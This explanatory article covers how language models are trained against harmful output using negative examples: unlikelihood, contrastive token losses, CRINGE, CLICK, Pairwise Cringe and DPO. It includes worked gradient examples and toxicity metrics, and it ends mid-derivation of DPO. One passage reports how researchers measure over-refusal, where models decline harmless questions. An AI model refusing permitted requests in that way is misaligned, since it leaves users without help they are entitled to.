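# Training language models by contrast with harmful alternatives: how it works and what it does not guarantee

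## Why show a language model what it should not say?

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on billions of words of writing, and the standard method trains it to imitate all of that writing, including any harmful text. Since about 2019, researchers have also shown models words or answers they should not produce and rewarded them for ranking better alternatives higher. The best-known method of this kind, direct preference optimization (DPO), has become a popular late stage in chatbot training.

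### How a model picks its next word

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. Tokens with larger logits get higher probabilities, and no token gets a probability of zero.

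Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I failed my driving test again," and the chatbot has begun its reply with "That is". In a toy vocabulary of four tokens, the logits are 2 for "tough", 1 for "pathetic", 1 for "fine" and −1 for "Tuesday". The softmax converts these to probabilities of about 56% for "tough", 21% each for "pathetic" and "fine", and 3% for "Tuesday". The program then adds either the most likely token or one drawn at random in these proportions, and repeats the process with the longer text. With a random draw, the chance of insulting the user here is about one in five.

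Training changes the logits to reduce a loss. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next in the training text. If that token was "tough", the loss is 0.58, and training reduces it by making "tough" more likely. The loss does not depend on whether the text is kind, so if the text read "That is pathetic", training would make "pathetic" more likely. It would also push harder, because the upward push on the logit equals one minus the token's current probability (0.44 for "tough", 0.79 for "pathetic").

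Some web text is toxic, even after filtering. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran an automatic toxicity detector over the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The detector rated 4.3% of the documents toxic, even though OpenAI had blocked a list of offensive forums. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a broader definition of harm and estimated the toxic share of three large web collections at 2.1% to 4.1%. Two of those collections had already been filtered by keyword.

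Training on toxic text can make a model's output more toxic. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small models from scratch on clean web text and added a growing share of posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. When 4chan posts made up 10% of the data, the toxicity of the model's output rose from 31 to 46 on a 100-point scale.

### What good examples leave undone

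An obvious remedy is to train the model further on good text only. Gehman and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, and it was one of the most effective remedies they compared, but the model still produced toxic text. The chance that a harmless prompt would draw at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 48% to 23%. For toxic prompts, it fell from 88% to 59%.

The toy example shows part of the reason. Suppose the next token in the training text is "tough", and one step of training changes the logits directly. The logit of "tough" goes up by 0.44, and every other logit goes down by that token's own probability: 0.21 for "pathetic", 0.21 for "fine", and 0.03 for "Tuesday". The new probabilities are roughly 71%, 14%, 14% and 2%. The step makes the insult "pathetic" less likely, but it lowers the probability of the harmless "fine" by exactly the same amount.

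*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the vocabulary at each step into the positive token (the one in the text), negative tokens (those the developer specifically wants to avoid) and irrelevant tokens (the rest). Cross-entropy contrasts the positive token with all the others, without distinguishing negative tokens from irrelevant ones. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues concede in a footnote that it lowers some tokens' probabilities more strongly than others, but, as the toy numbers show, the strength depends on how probable a token is, not on how harmful it is. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion by rewriting cross-entropy as a system of rewards. The token in the text receives a reward and every other token receives zero, so the others become less likely only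 because probabilities have to sum to one.

Training only on good answers can even make bad answers more likely. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, used a dataset that pairs each prompt with a chosen answer and a rejected one, and trained a 350-million-parameter model on the chosen answers alone. The probability of the rejected answers rose too. At any single position, raising one token's probability must lower the total probability of the others, because the softmax makes them sum to one. But a rejected answer is a separate text with its own positions, and it shares much with the chosen one, such as the topic and the conversational register. Hong and colleagues attribute the result partly to the model adapting to dialogue in general, with nothing in the loss to penalize unwanted answers.

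Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, compared the effects of training on correct and wrong answers to multiple-choice school science questions. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 6,615 correct answers raised its accuracy from 60% to 66%. Correct answers became more probable and irrelevant text less probable, but the probability of plausible wrong answers barely changed. They then trained a second copy on wrong answers and scored each option by how much more probable it was under the first copy than under the second, which raised accuracy to 81%. Accuracy rose fastest between 64 and 128 wrong answers, gaining nearly 15 points, whereas doubling the number of right answers added less than one point.

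The experiment provides little direct evidence about abusive chatbots, because it tested factual errors in a quiz and its two-copy arrangement cannot easily write text. It does support the narrower point that training on good examples is a poor way to lower the probability of similar bad responses.

### Negative examples and the idea of contrast

A negative example is a text or token that the developer shows the model as something it should not produce. *Two to Tango* (2026) points out that minimizing the ordinary loss on harmful answers would train the model towards harm, so their contribution to the update must have the opposite sign.

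Negative examples come from several places. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, used three of them in one system:

- People supply the first batch, for instance by labelling comments as toxic. Users of a deployed chatbot can do it too, with a thumbs-down button.
- A classifier, which is a second model that learns from those human labels, can then judge any amount of new text.
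- The model itself writes replies to the training prompts. The classifier labels them, and they join the training set for another round.

The model's own output is useful because, unlike the other sources, it contains the mistakes this particular model makes. But when the classifier mislabels that output, the model learns from the errors. Human labels can also be wrong, and Adolphs and colleagues warn of "trolls" who give wrong feedback on purpose.

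The choice of negatives also matters. Hamdan and Yuret found that the model learned more from a wrong option for the same question than from an answer to a different question. For "Which substance is a compound?", "salt water" is a better negative than "is playing the piano". Negatives like "salt water", which are hard to tell from the right answer, are called hard negatives. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) takes the idea further by training a dedicated model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning.

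Lowering the probability of a bad token is already something. A contrastive objective also says what should beat it. Take two replies to the learner driver:

- Preferred: "That's tough. Which part went wrong?"
- Harmful: "That's pathetic. Stay off the road."

A contrastive objective is a loss that falls as the model scores the preferred reply further above the harmful one. Training widens the difference between the two scores, called the margin. The same method works on single tokens, such as "tough" and "pathetic" at the same position.

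What the model learns from a contrast depends on how the two items differ. Li and colleagues applied DPO with a general-purpose set of preference pairs to the model they had trained on clean text, and its toxicity score fell from 31 to 30. Ordinary fine-tuning on good instruction data lowered it to 28. Pairs that mostly separate a better answer from a worse one are unlikely to teach a model much about abuse.

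### From repetition to abuse

The first losses of this family in language modelling addressed a more modest problem, which was that models of the late 2010s repeated themselves. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) reported that when a model always took its most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The paper introduced unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of chosen negative tokens while ordinary training continues on the rest. Repetition was a convenient place to start because any token that has already appeared in the passage is a candidate negative, so nobody has to label examples.

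Three years later, Jiang and colleagues added the contrast by setting each recently used token directly against the correct next one. Their method therefore requires a correct token, which a toxic reply doesn't provide because it shows only what the speaker should not have said. Adolphs and colleagues solved this in the same year by drawing a substitute from the model's own top predictions, which let the method work on abusive replies and self-contradiction. A related technique, negative training, had already been tried on malicious chatbot replies by He and Glass in 2019. In 2023, DPO applied the contrast to pairs of complete answers instead of tokens.

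### How researchers measure the result

To call such training a success, one needs a measure of harm and some measure of what the training may have damaged.

The most direct measure of harm is the share of replies that a classifier judges safe. When Adolphs and colleagues gave their chatbots toxic prompts, 59.4% of the untreated model's replies were judged safe. In their repeated rounds of training, the same classifier labelled the training replies and graded the final ones, so a model could score well by learning that classifier's quirks. They also checked the results with an unrelated detector, and their method scored better on that too.

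More recent work tends to use a "guard" model for such judgements. *ThinkSafe* (2026), for example, uses Llama Guard 3 to decide which answers are safe enough to train on. Guard models make many mistakes. When Mendu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on 1,680 labelled sentences, it caught 81% of the toxic ones, but only 56% of the sentences it flagged were toxic.

The second measure is a toxicity score on a fixed set of prompts, most often RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues built from 100,000 half-sentences of web text. The model continues each prompt 25 times. Perspective API, an online service for detecting abusive comments, then scores each continuation from 0 to 1, which one can read as the probability that it is toxic. Researchers usually report the highest toxicity score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts, and the probability that at least one of a prompt's continuations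 scores 0.5 or more. On harmless prompts, GPT-2's results were 0.51 and 48%.

The scorer has known faults. Its ratings matched the researchers' own on 80% of a sample of GPT-2's output, and Gehman and colleagues cite evidence that such detectors overrate the toxicity of text that is in African American English or merely mentions a minority identity. But on the sentences that Mendu and colleagues used for Llama Guard, Perspective API missed 45% of the toxic ones, while 82% of those it flagged were toxic.

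*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) still used the same prompts and the same scorer, Perspective API. According to the API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active only until December 31, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to score new models with the tool that produced the older results. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls the API the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement and documents how far research came to depend on this one proprietary tool.

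Perplexity measures damage to the model's general command of language. It is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss on human text that the model has not seen, so lower is better. A perplexity of 18 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. The result can depend on the length of the test passages. The contrastive loss used by Jiang and colleagues raised perplexity from 18.0 to 18.7 on passages of 512 tokens, but from 26 to 64 on passages of 50 tokens. They call the effect minor, which seems accurate only for the longer passages.

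For chatbots, researchers often report F1, the overlap between the words of the model's reply and those of a human reply to the same message. If the model writes six words, the human writes eight, and they share three, precision is 3/6, recall is 3/8, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.43. Scores are low because a message has many good replies; every system that Adolphs and colleagues tested for safety scored between 15 and 17 out of 100. They used F1 on ordinary conversation to catch models that had become safe by becoming bland. Their best model showed that this risk is real when it answered a string of obscenities with sympathy and a question about pets, a safe reply that would not suit most messages.

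The last measure, the refusal rate, is for detecting models that decline too much. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score, so researchers also ask models harmless questions that look harmful, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and count the refusals. XSTest is a common set of such questions, and *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) sorts the replies to it into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Partial refusals make papers hard to compare, because a hedged, incomplete answer can count as helpful in one paper and as over-refusal in another.

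## How does a loss push a harmful token down and a preferred one up?

Suppose a chatbot has written "You are a" and has four candidates for the next token. The insult "loser" has a logit of 2, "friend" has 1, "person" has 0.5, and the unrelated word "kettle" has −1. The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. Unlikelihood training, the contrastive token loss and the CRINGE loss would all lower the logit of "loser", but they differ in which other logits they raise.

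The comparison uses the gradient of each loss, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if a given logit rose. Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient, so it lowers a logit with a gradient of +0.61 and raises one with a gradient of −0.35. As in the driving-test example, one step here changes each logit by the full size of its gradient. Real steps are much smaller and change the network's weights rather than changing the logits directly.

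### Unlikelihood: one token down, all the others up

The unlikelihood loss for a single negative token is

loss = −log(1 − p(negative))

The loss is 0.94 when "loser" has a probability of 0.61. It would be 0.05 if that probability were 0.05, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches one.

The gradient takes two steps to derive. Write p for the probability of the insult. The loss rises with p at a rate of 1/(1 − p), and p rises with the insult's own logit at a rate of p(1 − p), which is a standard property of the softmax. The product of the two is p, so the gradient on the insult's logit is simply its probability, +0.61. Raising the logit of some other token j takes probability away from the insult at a rate of p × p(j). Multiplying that by 1/(1 − p) gives

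gradient on token j = −p(j) × p / (1 − p)

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of the insult, here 1.56. The gradients on "friend", "person" and "kettle" are therefore about −0.35, −0.21 and −0.05. All three are negative, so training makes these tokens more likely, even "kettle", which makes no sense here. After one step the probabilities are roughly 39% for "loser", 37% for "friend", 20% for "person" and 3.7% for "kettle", up from 3.0%.

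"Friend" gains the most only because the model already rated it highest among the remaining tokens. Jiang and colleagues regard the promotion of irrelevant tokens as a defect, because a promoted token may later appear as an error. The damage is slight in this example. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens, but their upward pushes add up to no more than the downward push on the insult, and the most likely tokens receive most of the upward push.

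Whether this spreading is a fault also depends on the purpose. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies unlikelihood to wrong solutions to which a model assigns high probability. This deliberately spreads probability over other possible steps, so that the model will try several routes to an answer. That is sensible for a maths problem, where a checker can later discard the bad routes, but a chatbot talking to a user has no such later check.

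In practice, unlikelihood seldom works alone. Welleck and colleagues added it to cross-entropy at the same position, with a weight α on the unlikelihood term. Cross-entropy pulls irrelevant tokens down while unlikelihood pushes them up. The combined gradient on an irrelevant token j is

p(j) × (1 − α × p / (1 − p))

This gradient is positive, so the token goes down, as long as the negative token's probability is below 1/(1 + α). When α is 1, the threshold is one half. The insult's probability in the example is above that, so if "friend" is the correct token, "person" and "kettle" still rise, but with gradients of only −0.08 and −0.02. If the insult had started at a probability of 0.4, both would have fallen. The claim that unlikelihood promotes irrelevant tokens is therefore true of the unlikelihood term but often false of the training as a whole.

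Above the same threshold, the gradient on the correct token remains negative, so training pushes that token up. For "friend", the gradient is −1.13, compared with −0.78 from cross-entropy alone, and a single step raises the word's probability from 22% to 66%. Welleck and colleagues had correctly concluded that the upward push on the correct token grows with the probability of the negative token. *Straight to the Gradient* (Lin, Han and Joty, 2021) argues that training lowers the correct token's probability above this threshold, but its argument wrongly assumes that training works to shrink the gradient rather than the loss.

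Toxic replies are a less favourable case for unlikelihood. As a baseline for CRINGE, Adolphs and colleagues applied cross-entropy to good replies and unlikelihood to bad ones. Where a bad reply contains an insult, there is no correct token, and so no cross-entropy term to offset the promotion of words like "kettle" at that position.

### Several negatives at once

Training against repetition usually involves many negative tokens at each position. The unlikelihood loss then adds up one term per negative token, and these terms interfere. Each term pushes its own token down and every other token up, including the other negatives. For a negative token i, the gradient that Jiang and colleagues derive is

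p(i) × (1 − sum of the odds of the other negative tokens)

If two negative tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the odds of the first are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the gradient on the second token's logit is 0.1 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.05. Because this gradient is negative, training raises the second token's logit, even though the developer marked that token as unwanted. If the remaining 0.3 belongs to a single harmless token, one step raises the second token's probability from 10% to about 11%.

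This can happen only when the other negatives together hold more than half of the probability. It also tends to correct itself. The same step takes the first negative from 60% to 37%, which is below half, so from then on training pushes both negatives down. The effect is therefore confined to positions where the model strongly favours some unwanted token, though these are the positions the developer most wants to repair.

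### The contrastive token loss: naming the winner

The contrastive token loss of Jiang and colleagues uses the correct token, or label, as well as the negatives:

loss = log(1 + sum over negatives of exp(negative logit − label logit))

This formula has the same form as cross-entropy. If the sum runs over every token except the label, the result is the negative logarithm of the label's probability. In the example, with "friend" as the label, the terms for "loser", "person" and "kettle" are 2.72, 0.61 and 0.14. The logarithm of one plus their sum is 1.50, which is the cross-entropy loss at a probability of 0.22. The contrastive token loss is cross-entropy on a vocabulary that contains only the label and the negatives, so it drops "person" and "kettle" from the sum and keeps "loser", which gives 1.31.

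Cross-entropy pushes each wrong token down by its probability. The contrastive token loss instead pushes each negative down by its share of the combined probability of the label and the negatives. For "loser", the gradient is 0.61/(0.61 + 0.22), or +0.73. The label's gradient is −0.73, which pushes it up. "Person" and "kettle" do not appear in the loss, so their gradients are zero.

| Loss | "loser" (negative) | "friend" (preferred) | "person" (irrelevant) | "kettle" (irrelevant) |
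|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, with "friend" as label | +0.61 | −0.78 | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Unlikelihood against "loser" | +0.61 | −0.35 | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Contrastive token, "friend" against "loser" | +0.73 | −0.73 | 0 | 0 |

The signs match Jiang and colleagues' comparison of three losses. In their summary, cross-entropy promotes the label token and suppresses all others. Unlikelihood promotes irrelevant tokens and may push a negative token up or down. The contrastive token loss promotes the label, suppresses the negatives and leaves irrelevant tokens unchanged.

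Unlikelihood pushes the insult down no harder than cross-entropy does, but it can do so without a correct token, or on top of cross-entropy when there is one. Compared with unlikelihood, the contrastive token loss pushes the insult down only a little harder but pushes "friend" up twice as hard.

With several negatives, the shares also prevent the interference that affects unlikelihood, because a share is never below zero and so training never promotes a negative token. For example, if the negatives have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 and the label has 0.2, the gradients are +0.67 and +0.11 on the negatives and −0.78 on the label. Jiang and colleagues also count repeated words once per occurrence, so the more often a word has already appeared, the harder training pushes it down. If "loser" counted three times, its gradient would be +0.89 instead of +0.73.

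"Unchanged" describes the logits, not the probabilities. After one contrastive step in the example, the insult has fallen to 32% and "friend" has risen to 50%, but "person" has also risen from 13.6% to 14.7% and "kettle" from 3.0% to 3.3%, even though their logits have not changed. Their probabilities rise because the total by which the softmax divides has shrunk: the insult's term in that total fell by more than the term for "friend" rose. Once "friend" is ahead, further steps increase the total, and the probabilities of "person" and "kettle" fall.

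In a real network, the logits of the other tokens move too. The model computes each logit by multiplying a hidden state, the list of numbers that summarizes the text so far, by a vector belonging to the token. A contrastive step shifts the hidden state towards the vector for "friend" and away from the vector for "loser". The logit of a word whose vector is close to that of "friend", perhaps "buddy", would therefore rise, and the logits of words close to "loser" would fall. Some of this is welcome, since a developer who marks one insult would like its synonyms to become rarer as well. But the zeros in the table describe only the loss, not all the changes that happen in training.

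Pushing "friend" up and "loser" down separately is not equivalent to contrasting them. Jiang and colleagues tried a separate loss, adapted from noise-contrastive estimation, which trains the label's logit to be high and the negatives' logits to be low without comparing them. But logits matter only relative to each other, so adding 10 to all four would leave every probability the same. Suppose "friend" has a logit of 10 and "loser" has 5, which makes "friend" about 150 times as likely. The separate loss would still push "loser" down with a gradient of +0.99, because 5 counts as high. The contrastive gradient would be +0.007, because it depends only on the margin between the two logits, which also determines how often the model would choose one token over the other.

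### CRINGE: taking the preferred token from the model

A toxic reply has no label, so Adolphs and colleagues keep the formula and let one of the model's own top predictions stand in. For each token of the reply, the program does the following:

1. It feeds the model the prompt and the harmful reply up to that position, and reads off the logits of all possible next tokens.
2. It keeps the k tokens with the highest logits, leaving out the harmful token if it is among them.
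3. It applies the softmax to those k logits alone and draws one token at random from the resulting probabilities.
4. It computes the loss from two logits, that of the harmful token and that of the substitute:

loss = log(1 + exp(negative logit − sampled positive logit))

With k set to 2, the candidates in the example are "friend" and "person". The softmax over their logits gives "friend" a 62% chance and "person" a 38% chance. If the program draws "friend", the loss is the contrastive token loss with a single negative, and its gradients are +0.73 on the insult, −0.73 on "friend" and zero on the rest. If it draws "person", the gradients are +0.82 on the insult and −0.82 on "person".

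The push is therefore stronger when the substitute is less likely. That is reasonable for a loss that measures how much less likely the substitute is than the insult, but it makes the choice of k important. With k at 3, the program would draw "kettle" about 8% of the time and push it up by 0.95 each time, which is harder than it ever pushes "friend".

Averaged over many draws with k at 3, CRINGE's upward pushes are 0.42 on "friend", 0.28 on "person" and 0.07 on "kettle". Unlikelihood gives similar values of 0.35, 0.21 and 0.05. If k covered the whole vocabulary, the average CRINGE push on a token would equal the unlikelihood push divided by the combined probability of that token and the negative one, so CRINGE would promote every irrelevant token at least as strongly as unlikelihood does. The cut-off at k prevents this by limiting which tokens can be promoted. Adolphs and colleagues set k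 to 5 in their experiments, so at any position only five tokens can receive an upward push directly from the loss.

Good replies enter the training in the usual way, through cross-entropy, and the full objective is

cross-entropy on good examples + α × CRINGE loss on negative examples

The weight α multiplies the gradients from the negative examples. The push of 0.73 becomes 0.37 with α at 0.5 and 3.66 with α at 5, the lowest and highest values that Adolphs and colleagues tried. They use α to balance removing a fault against preserving ordinary conversation. No formula gives the right value, so developers have to try several and measure both effects.

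### Ordinary words in a bad reply

Training against repetition picks out individual tokens as negatives, but training against abuse usually starts from a label on the whole reply, so every token in it becomes a negative. In "That's pathetic. Stay off the road", only "pathetic" is an insult, yet the loss applies equally to "That's", "the" and the full stop.

Much of unlikelihood's force falls on words that nobody objects to. It pushes a token down by an amount equal to its probability, so it pushes hardest on the tokens the model is surest of, and those are mostly grammatical. Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.9 after "Stay off", and "my" 0.05. Unlikelihood pushes "the" down by 0.9 and "pathetic", which had a probability of 21% in the driving-test example, by 0.21. CRINGE has the same weakness. If it draws "my" as the substitute for "the" and "tough" as the substitute for "pathetic",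 the pushes are 0.95 and 0.27. Training on good replies repairs some of the damage, since they also contain "the", and the better reply to the learner driver also begins with "That's".

In *Negative Self-Distillation*, Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) address the problem for unlikelihood partly by choosing which tokens to penalize. They run the same model twice over a text, once normally and once with an instruction to reason carelessly, and compare each token's probabilities. If the instruction raises a token's probability, they multiply the penalty by the size of the increase. Otherwise, they apply no penalty. For abuse, the instruction could be to write rudely, which should make "pathetic" more likely but barely change the probability of "the".

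Their other change replaces the loss −log(1 − p) with 1/(2 − p), which never exceeds one. Leaving the first multiplier aside, the gradient on the negative token becomes p(1 − p)/(2 − p)². It peaks at 0.125 when p is two-thirds and falls to 0.01 when p reaches 0.99, where the gradient of ordinary unlikelihood would be near its maximum. The small gradient at high p protects punctuation, but it would also protect an insult that the model was almost certain to produce. This is a drawback for safety training, though it matters less in mathematical reasoning, for which Pei and colleagues designed and tested the method.

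Mu and colleagues solve the same problem with a very small weight. They warn of exploding gradients that overwrite what the model has learned, because unlikelihood multiplies its push on the other tokens by p/(1 − p), which reaches 99 when the negative token has a probability of 0.99. "Exploding" is too strong, since the factor multiplies the other tokens' probabilities, which at that point total only 0.01. Their upward pushes therefore add up to 0.99 and can never exceed one. Cross-entropy would push each of these tokens down by its own small probability, and the real difficulty is that unlikelihood pushes it up 99 times as hard.

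Mu and colleagues addressed this by setting α to 0.0001, which gave the best results of the three values they compared. Tripling it lowered a small model's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 35% to 27%. Adolphs and colleagues tried values at least a thousand times larger, from 0.1 to 5, when they applied unlikelihood to chatbot replies. The gap is probably due to the choice of negatives. Mu and colleagues picked long wrong solutions that the model found highly probable, so most of the tokens were probably ordinary ones that the model predicted confidently. A weight that works well with one set of negative examples may therefore do serious damage with another.

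### When the substitute is harmful too

CRINGE replaces the missing label with a guess from the model being trained. Adolphs and colleagues call the model an "approximate oracle" and list as a limitation that it must already be good enough to offer reasonable candidates. They found improvements with chatbots of 400 million and about 3 billion parameters, but did not study how the model's quality affects the method.

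The example shows what happens when the assumption fails if we replace "friend" with a second insult, "fool", and keep its logit at 1. The two insults then have 83% of the probability. If CRINGE draws "fool" as the substitute for "loser", the gradients are still +0.73 and −0.73, and one step takes "loser" from 61% to 32% and "fool" from 22% to 50%. The loss has fallen and the margin has moved as intended, but the chance of an insult is still 82%.

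If the program draws "person" instead, the step lowers the chance of an insult to 59%. With k at 2, the program draws "person" 38% of the time, so the model would still improve over many draws. Unlikelihood, which always spreads its push across the other tokens, would lower the chance of an insult to 76% in one step. Which method does better at such a position depends on the mix of top k candidates. If they are all insults, CRINGE can only shift probability from one insult to another.

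The formula contains two logits but no term for what either token means. A token counts as "positive" if the model rated it highly and it was not the token in the harmful reply, so a synonym for an insult in that reply can qualify.

This is a real possibility for the models in question, because the untreated chatbot gave many unsafe replies to toxic prompts, so harmful words must often have been among its top predictions. The candidates also depend on the position in the reply. At the start of a harmful reply, the model predicts from the user's message alone, and a civil word is often among the candidates. The program feeds in the harmful reply as written, so by the fifth or sixth token the preceding text already contains the insult, and the candidates are continuations of an insulting remark. In "That's pathetic. Stay off the road", a likely substitute for "road" is "streets", which makes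 the reply no kinder.

Two features of the method reduce the risk. The draws are random, so over many examples the harmful token has to fall below several different candidates, some of which will usually be harmless. Repeated training rounds help more, because if the model learns to write "fool" in the first round, that word can become a negative token in the next. This works only if the classifier recognizes the new insult, and Adolphs and colleagues ran at most two rounds. Their chatbots' good safety scores suggest that enough of the substitutes were harmless. If nearly all of a model's likely tokens at a given position are harmful, someone has to supply a better reply for it to learn from.

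## How is the contrast made between whole answers?

Many harmful answers contain no harmful words. If a user insults an ethnic group and the chatbot replies "Yes, I agree", each token of the reply is harmless on its own. *CLICK* (Zheng, Ke et al., 2023) includes such agreement among the offensive behaviours to be removed. Instructions for robbing a bank likewise consist mostly of words such as "wait", "guard" and "door". People have to judge such answers as wholes, so the training data often consists of pairs of complete answers to the same prompt. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) explains that in safety training, the preferred answer can be a refusal and the rejected one a harmful reply.

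### Scoring a whole answer

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(answer) = log p(first token) + log p(second token) + … + log p(last token)

Suppose the chatbot is choosing between two short replies to the learner driver:

| Reply | Token probabilities | Probability of reply | Log-probability |
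|---|---|---|---|
| "Which part went wrong" (preferred) | 0.01, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.0012 | −6.73 |
| "Stay off the road" (harmful) | 0.02, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.0036 | −5.63 |

The margin is −6.73 − (−5.63) = −1.10, so the harmful reply is three times as likely as the preferred one. Real answers are longer, so their log-probabilities are much lower. An answer of 300 tokens with a typical token probability of 0.5 has a log-probability of about −208. Margins of 20 or 30 in either direction are not unusual.

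Lowering the log-probability of the harmful reply pushes each token's logit down by one minus the token's probability. The pushes are 0.98 on "Stay", 0.5 on "off", 0.1 on "the" and 0.6 on "road". Unlikelihood training would instead push each logit down by the token's probability, which is 0.02 for "Stay" and 0.9 for "the". The whole-answer score therefore acts mainly on the word that turned the reply hostile and pushes much less on grammatical words such as "the". If both replies had begun with "That's", that token would have added the same amount to both sums and cancelled out of the margin. This supports the claim by Zheng and colleagues that contrasting whole answers lets training concentrate more on the tokens that lead to harm.

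The drawback is that the push approaches its maximum as the answer becomes rarer, whereas unlikelihood's push on a token shrinks with the token's probability. A log-probability also has no lower limit, so training that only tried to reduce it would never finish. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tried this as a baseline, raising the log-probability of preferred answers and lowering that of rejected ones with nothing to limit the push. When they asked the resulting model to summarize a forum post, it wrote the word "when" over and over. They call this baseline unlikelihood, but the loss that Welleck and colleagues introduced pushes less as a token becomes rarer, so the failure is not good evidence against that loss.

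A loss on whole answers therefore needs some rule for easing off, and much of the difference between the methods lies in that rule.

### CLICK: a fixed target

Zheng and colleagues use the simplest rule, which is to stop at a fixed margin:

loss = cross-entropy on good text + α × max(0, γ − margin)

γ (gamma) is the target margin, and α sets the weight of the contrast. For removing toxic language, γ was 20 and α was 0.5. The pair in the example has a margin of −1.10, so its contrast term is 21.1. Training pushes the preferred reply's log-probability up and the harmful one's down, each with a constant strength of 0.5, until the margin reaches 20. At that point the preferred reply is about 485 million times as likely as the harmful one, and the contrast term is zero, so the pair has no further effect through that term. The cross-entropy term applies throughout and is meant to preserve the model's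 general command of language.

The model writes 20 continuations of each prompt, and a classifier labels each one as toxic or not. The program then ranks the continuations by probability and matches each toxic one with the most probable harmless one that ranks below it. If the second-ranked continuation is toxic and the first, fourth and sixth are harmless, the program picks the fourth. The first is already more probable than the toxic one, and raising its probability further might make the model overfit to it. The sixth may be less fluent, in which case preferring it would partly teach the model to write badly. This way of choosing the positive follows the same idea as hard negatives, that the two texts should differ in toxicity and in as little else as possible.

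### Pairwise Cringe: a gate that closes gradually

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, adapted the CRINGE loss to pairs of answers. For each pair, the program takes four steps:

1. It computes the margin, log p(preferred) − log p(harmful).
2. It turns the margin into a gate between zero and one, using the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).
3. It computes the ordinary CRINGE objective, with the preferred answer as the good example and the harmful one as the negative example.
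4. It multiplies the result by the gate.

The formulas are

gate = σ((b − margin) / τ)

loss = gate × (cross-entropy on preferred answer + α × CRINGE loss on harmful answer)

The bias b is the margin at which the gate is half open, and the temperature τ (tau) sets how gradually the gate closes. Xu and colleagues set b to −10 and τ to 10 in their first round of training on human preferences. With these values, the margin of −1.10 gives a gate of σ(−0.89), or 0.29. If the margin were 30, the gate would be σ(−4), or 0.018, and the pair would hardly affect the model.

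A negative b focuses training on pairs that the model gets badly wrong. With b at −10, the gate is more than half open only if the harmful answer is at least 22,000 times as likely as the preferred one. In the second round, Xu and colleagues lowered τ to 1, which made the gate act almost like a switch. The gate would be 0.99 at a margin of −15 but only 0.0001 for the driving-test pair.

The gate depends on the model's probabilities, so the loss has two gradient paths. One runs through the gate. Widening the margin closes the gate, which reduces the loss. The strength of this path is the bracketed sum times gate × (1 − gate)/τ. With the first-round settings, the sum in the example is close to 6.73, nearly all of it cross-entropy, so the strength is 6.73 × 0.29 × 0.71/10, or about 0.14. This path pushes the probability of the whole preferred reply up and that of the whole harmful reply down,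 both with that strength.

The other path runs through the bracketed sum, with the gate acting as a weight. It pushes the preferred reply's log-probability up by a further 0.29. It also contrasts each harmful token with a substitute, as CRINGE always does, but α was only 0.01, so these pushes cannot exceed 0.003. At these settings, nearly all the pressure on the harmful answer comes through the gate rather than from the token-level contrast.

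This would help explain why Xu and colleagues got worse results with a gate that switches straight from one to zero. A step has no slope, so no gradient passes through the gate, which they also suspect is the cause.

Their formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but their published code divides it by the number of tokens. Margins per token are small, and the gate would move only from 0.29 to 0.25 as they go from −1 to 1. If the experiments used the code as printed, the gate did little to single out the difficult pairs, though its gradient would still have widened the margins.

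### DPO: measuring change from a reference model

Rafailov and colleagues reached a similar loss from a different starting point. The usual way to train a chatbot on human preferences was to fit a separate reward model to people's choices and then use reinforcement learning to find a language model that earns high rewards. DPO removes the separate reward model through some algebra:

1. Assume that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons.
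2. Look for the language model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty of β (beta) times its divergence from a reference model. The best possible solution is p(answer) = p_ref(answer) × exp(r/β) / Z, where Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to one.
3. Solve this for the reward, which gives r = β × log(p/p_ref) + β × log Z. Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer.
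4. Subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels.

Putting the difference into the formula from the first step and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β × (margin − reference margin))

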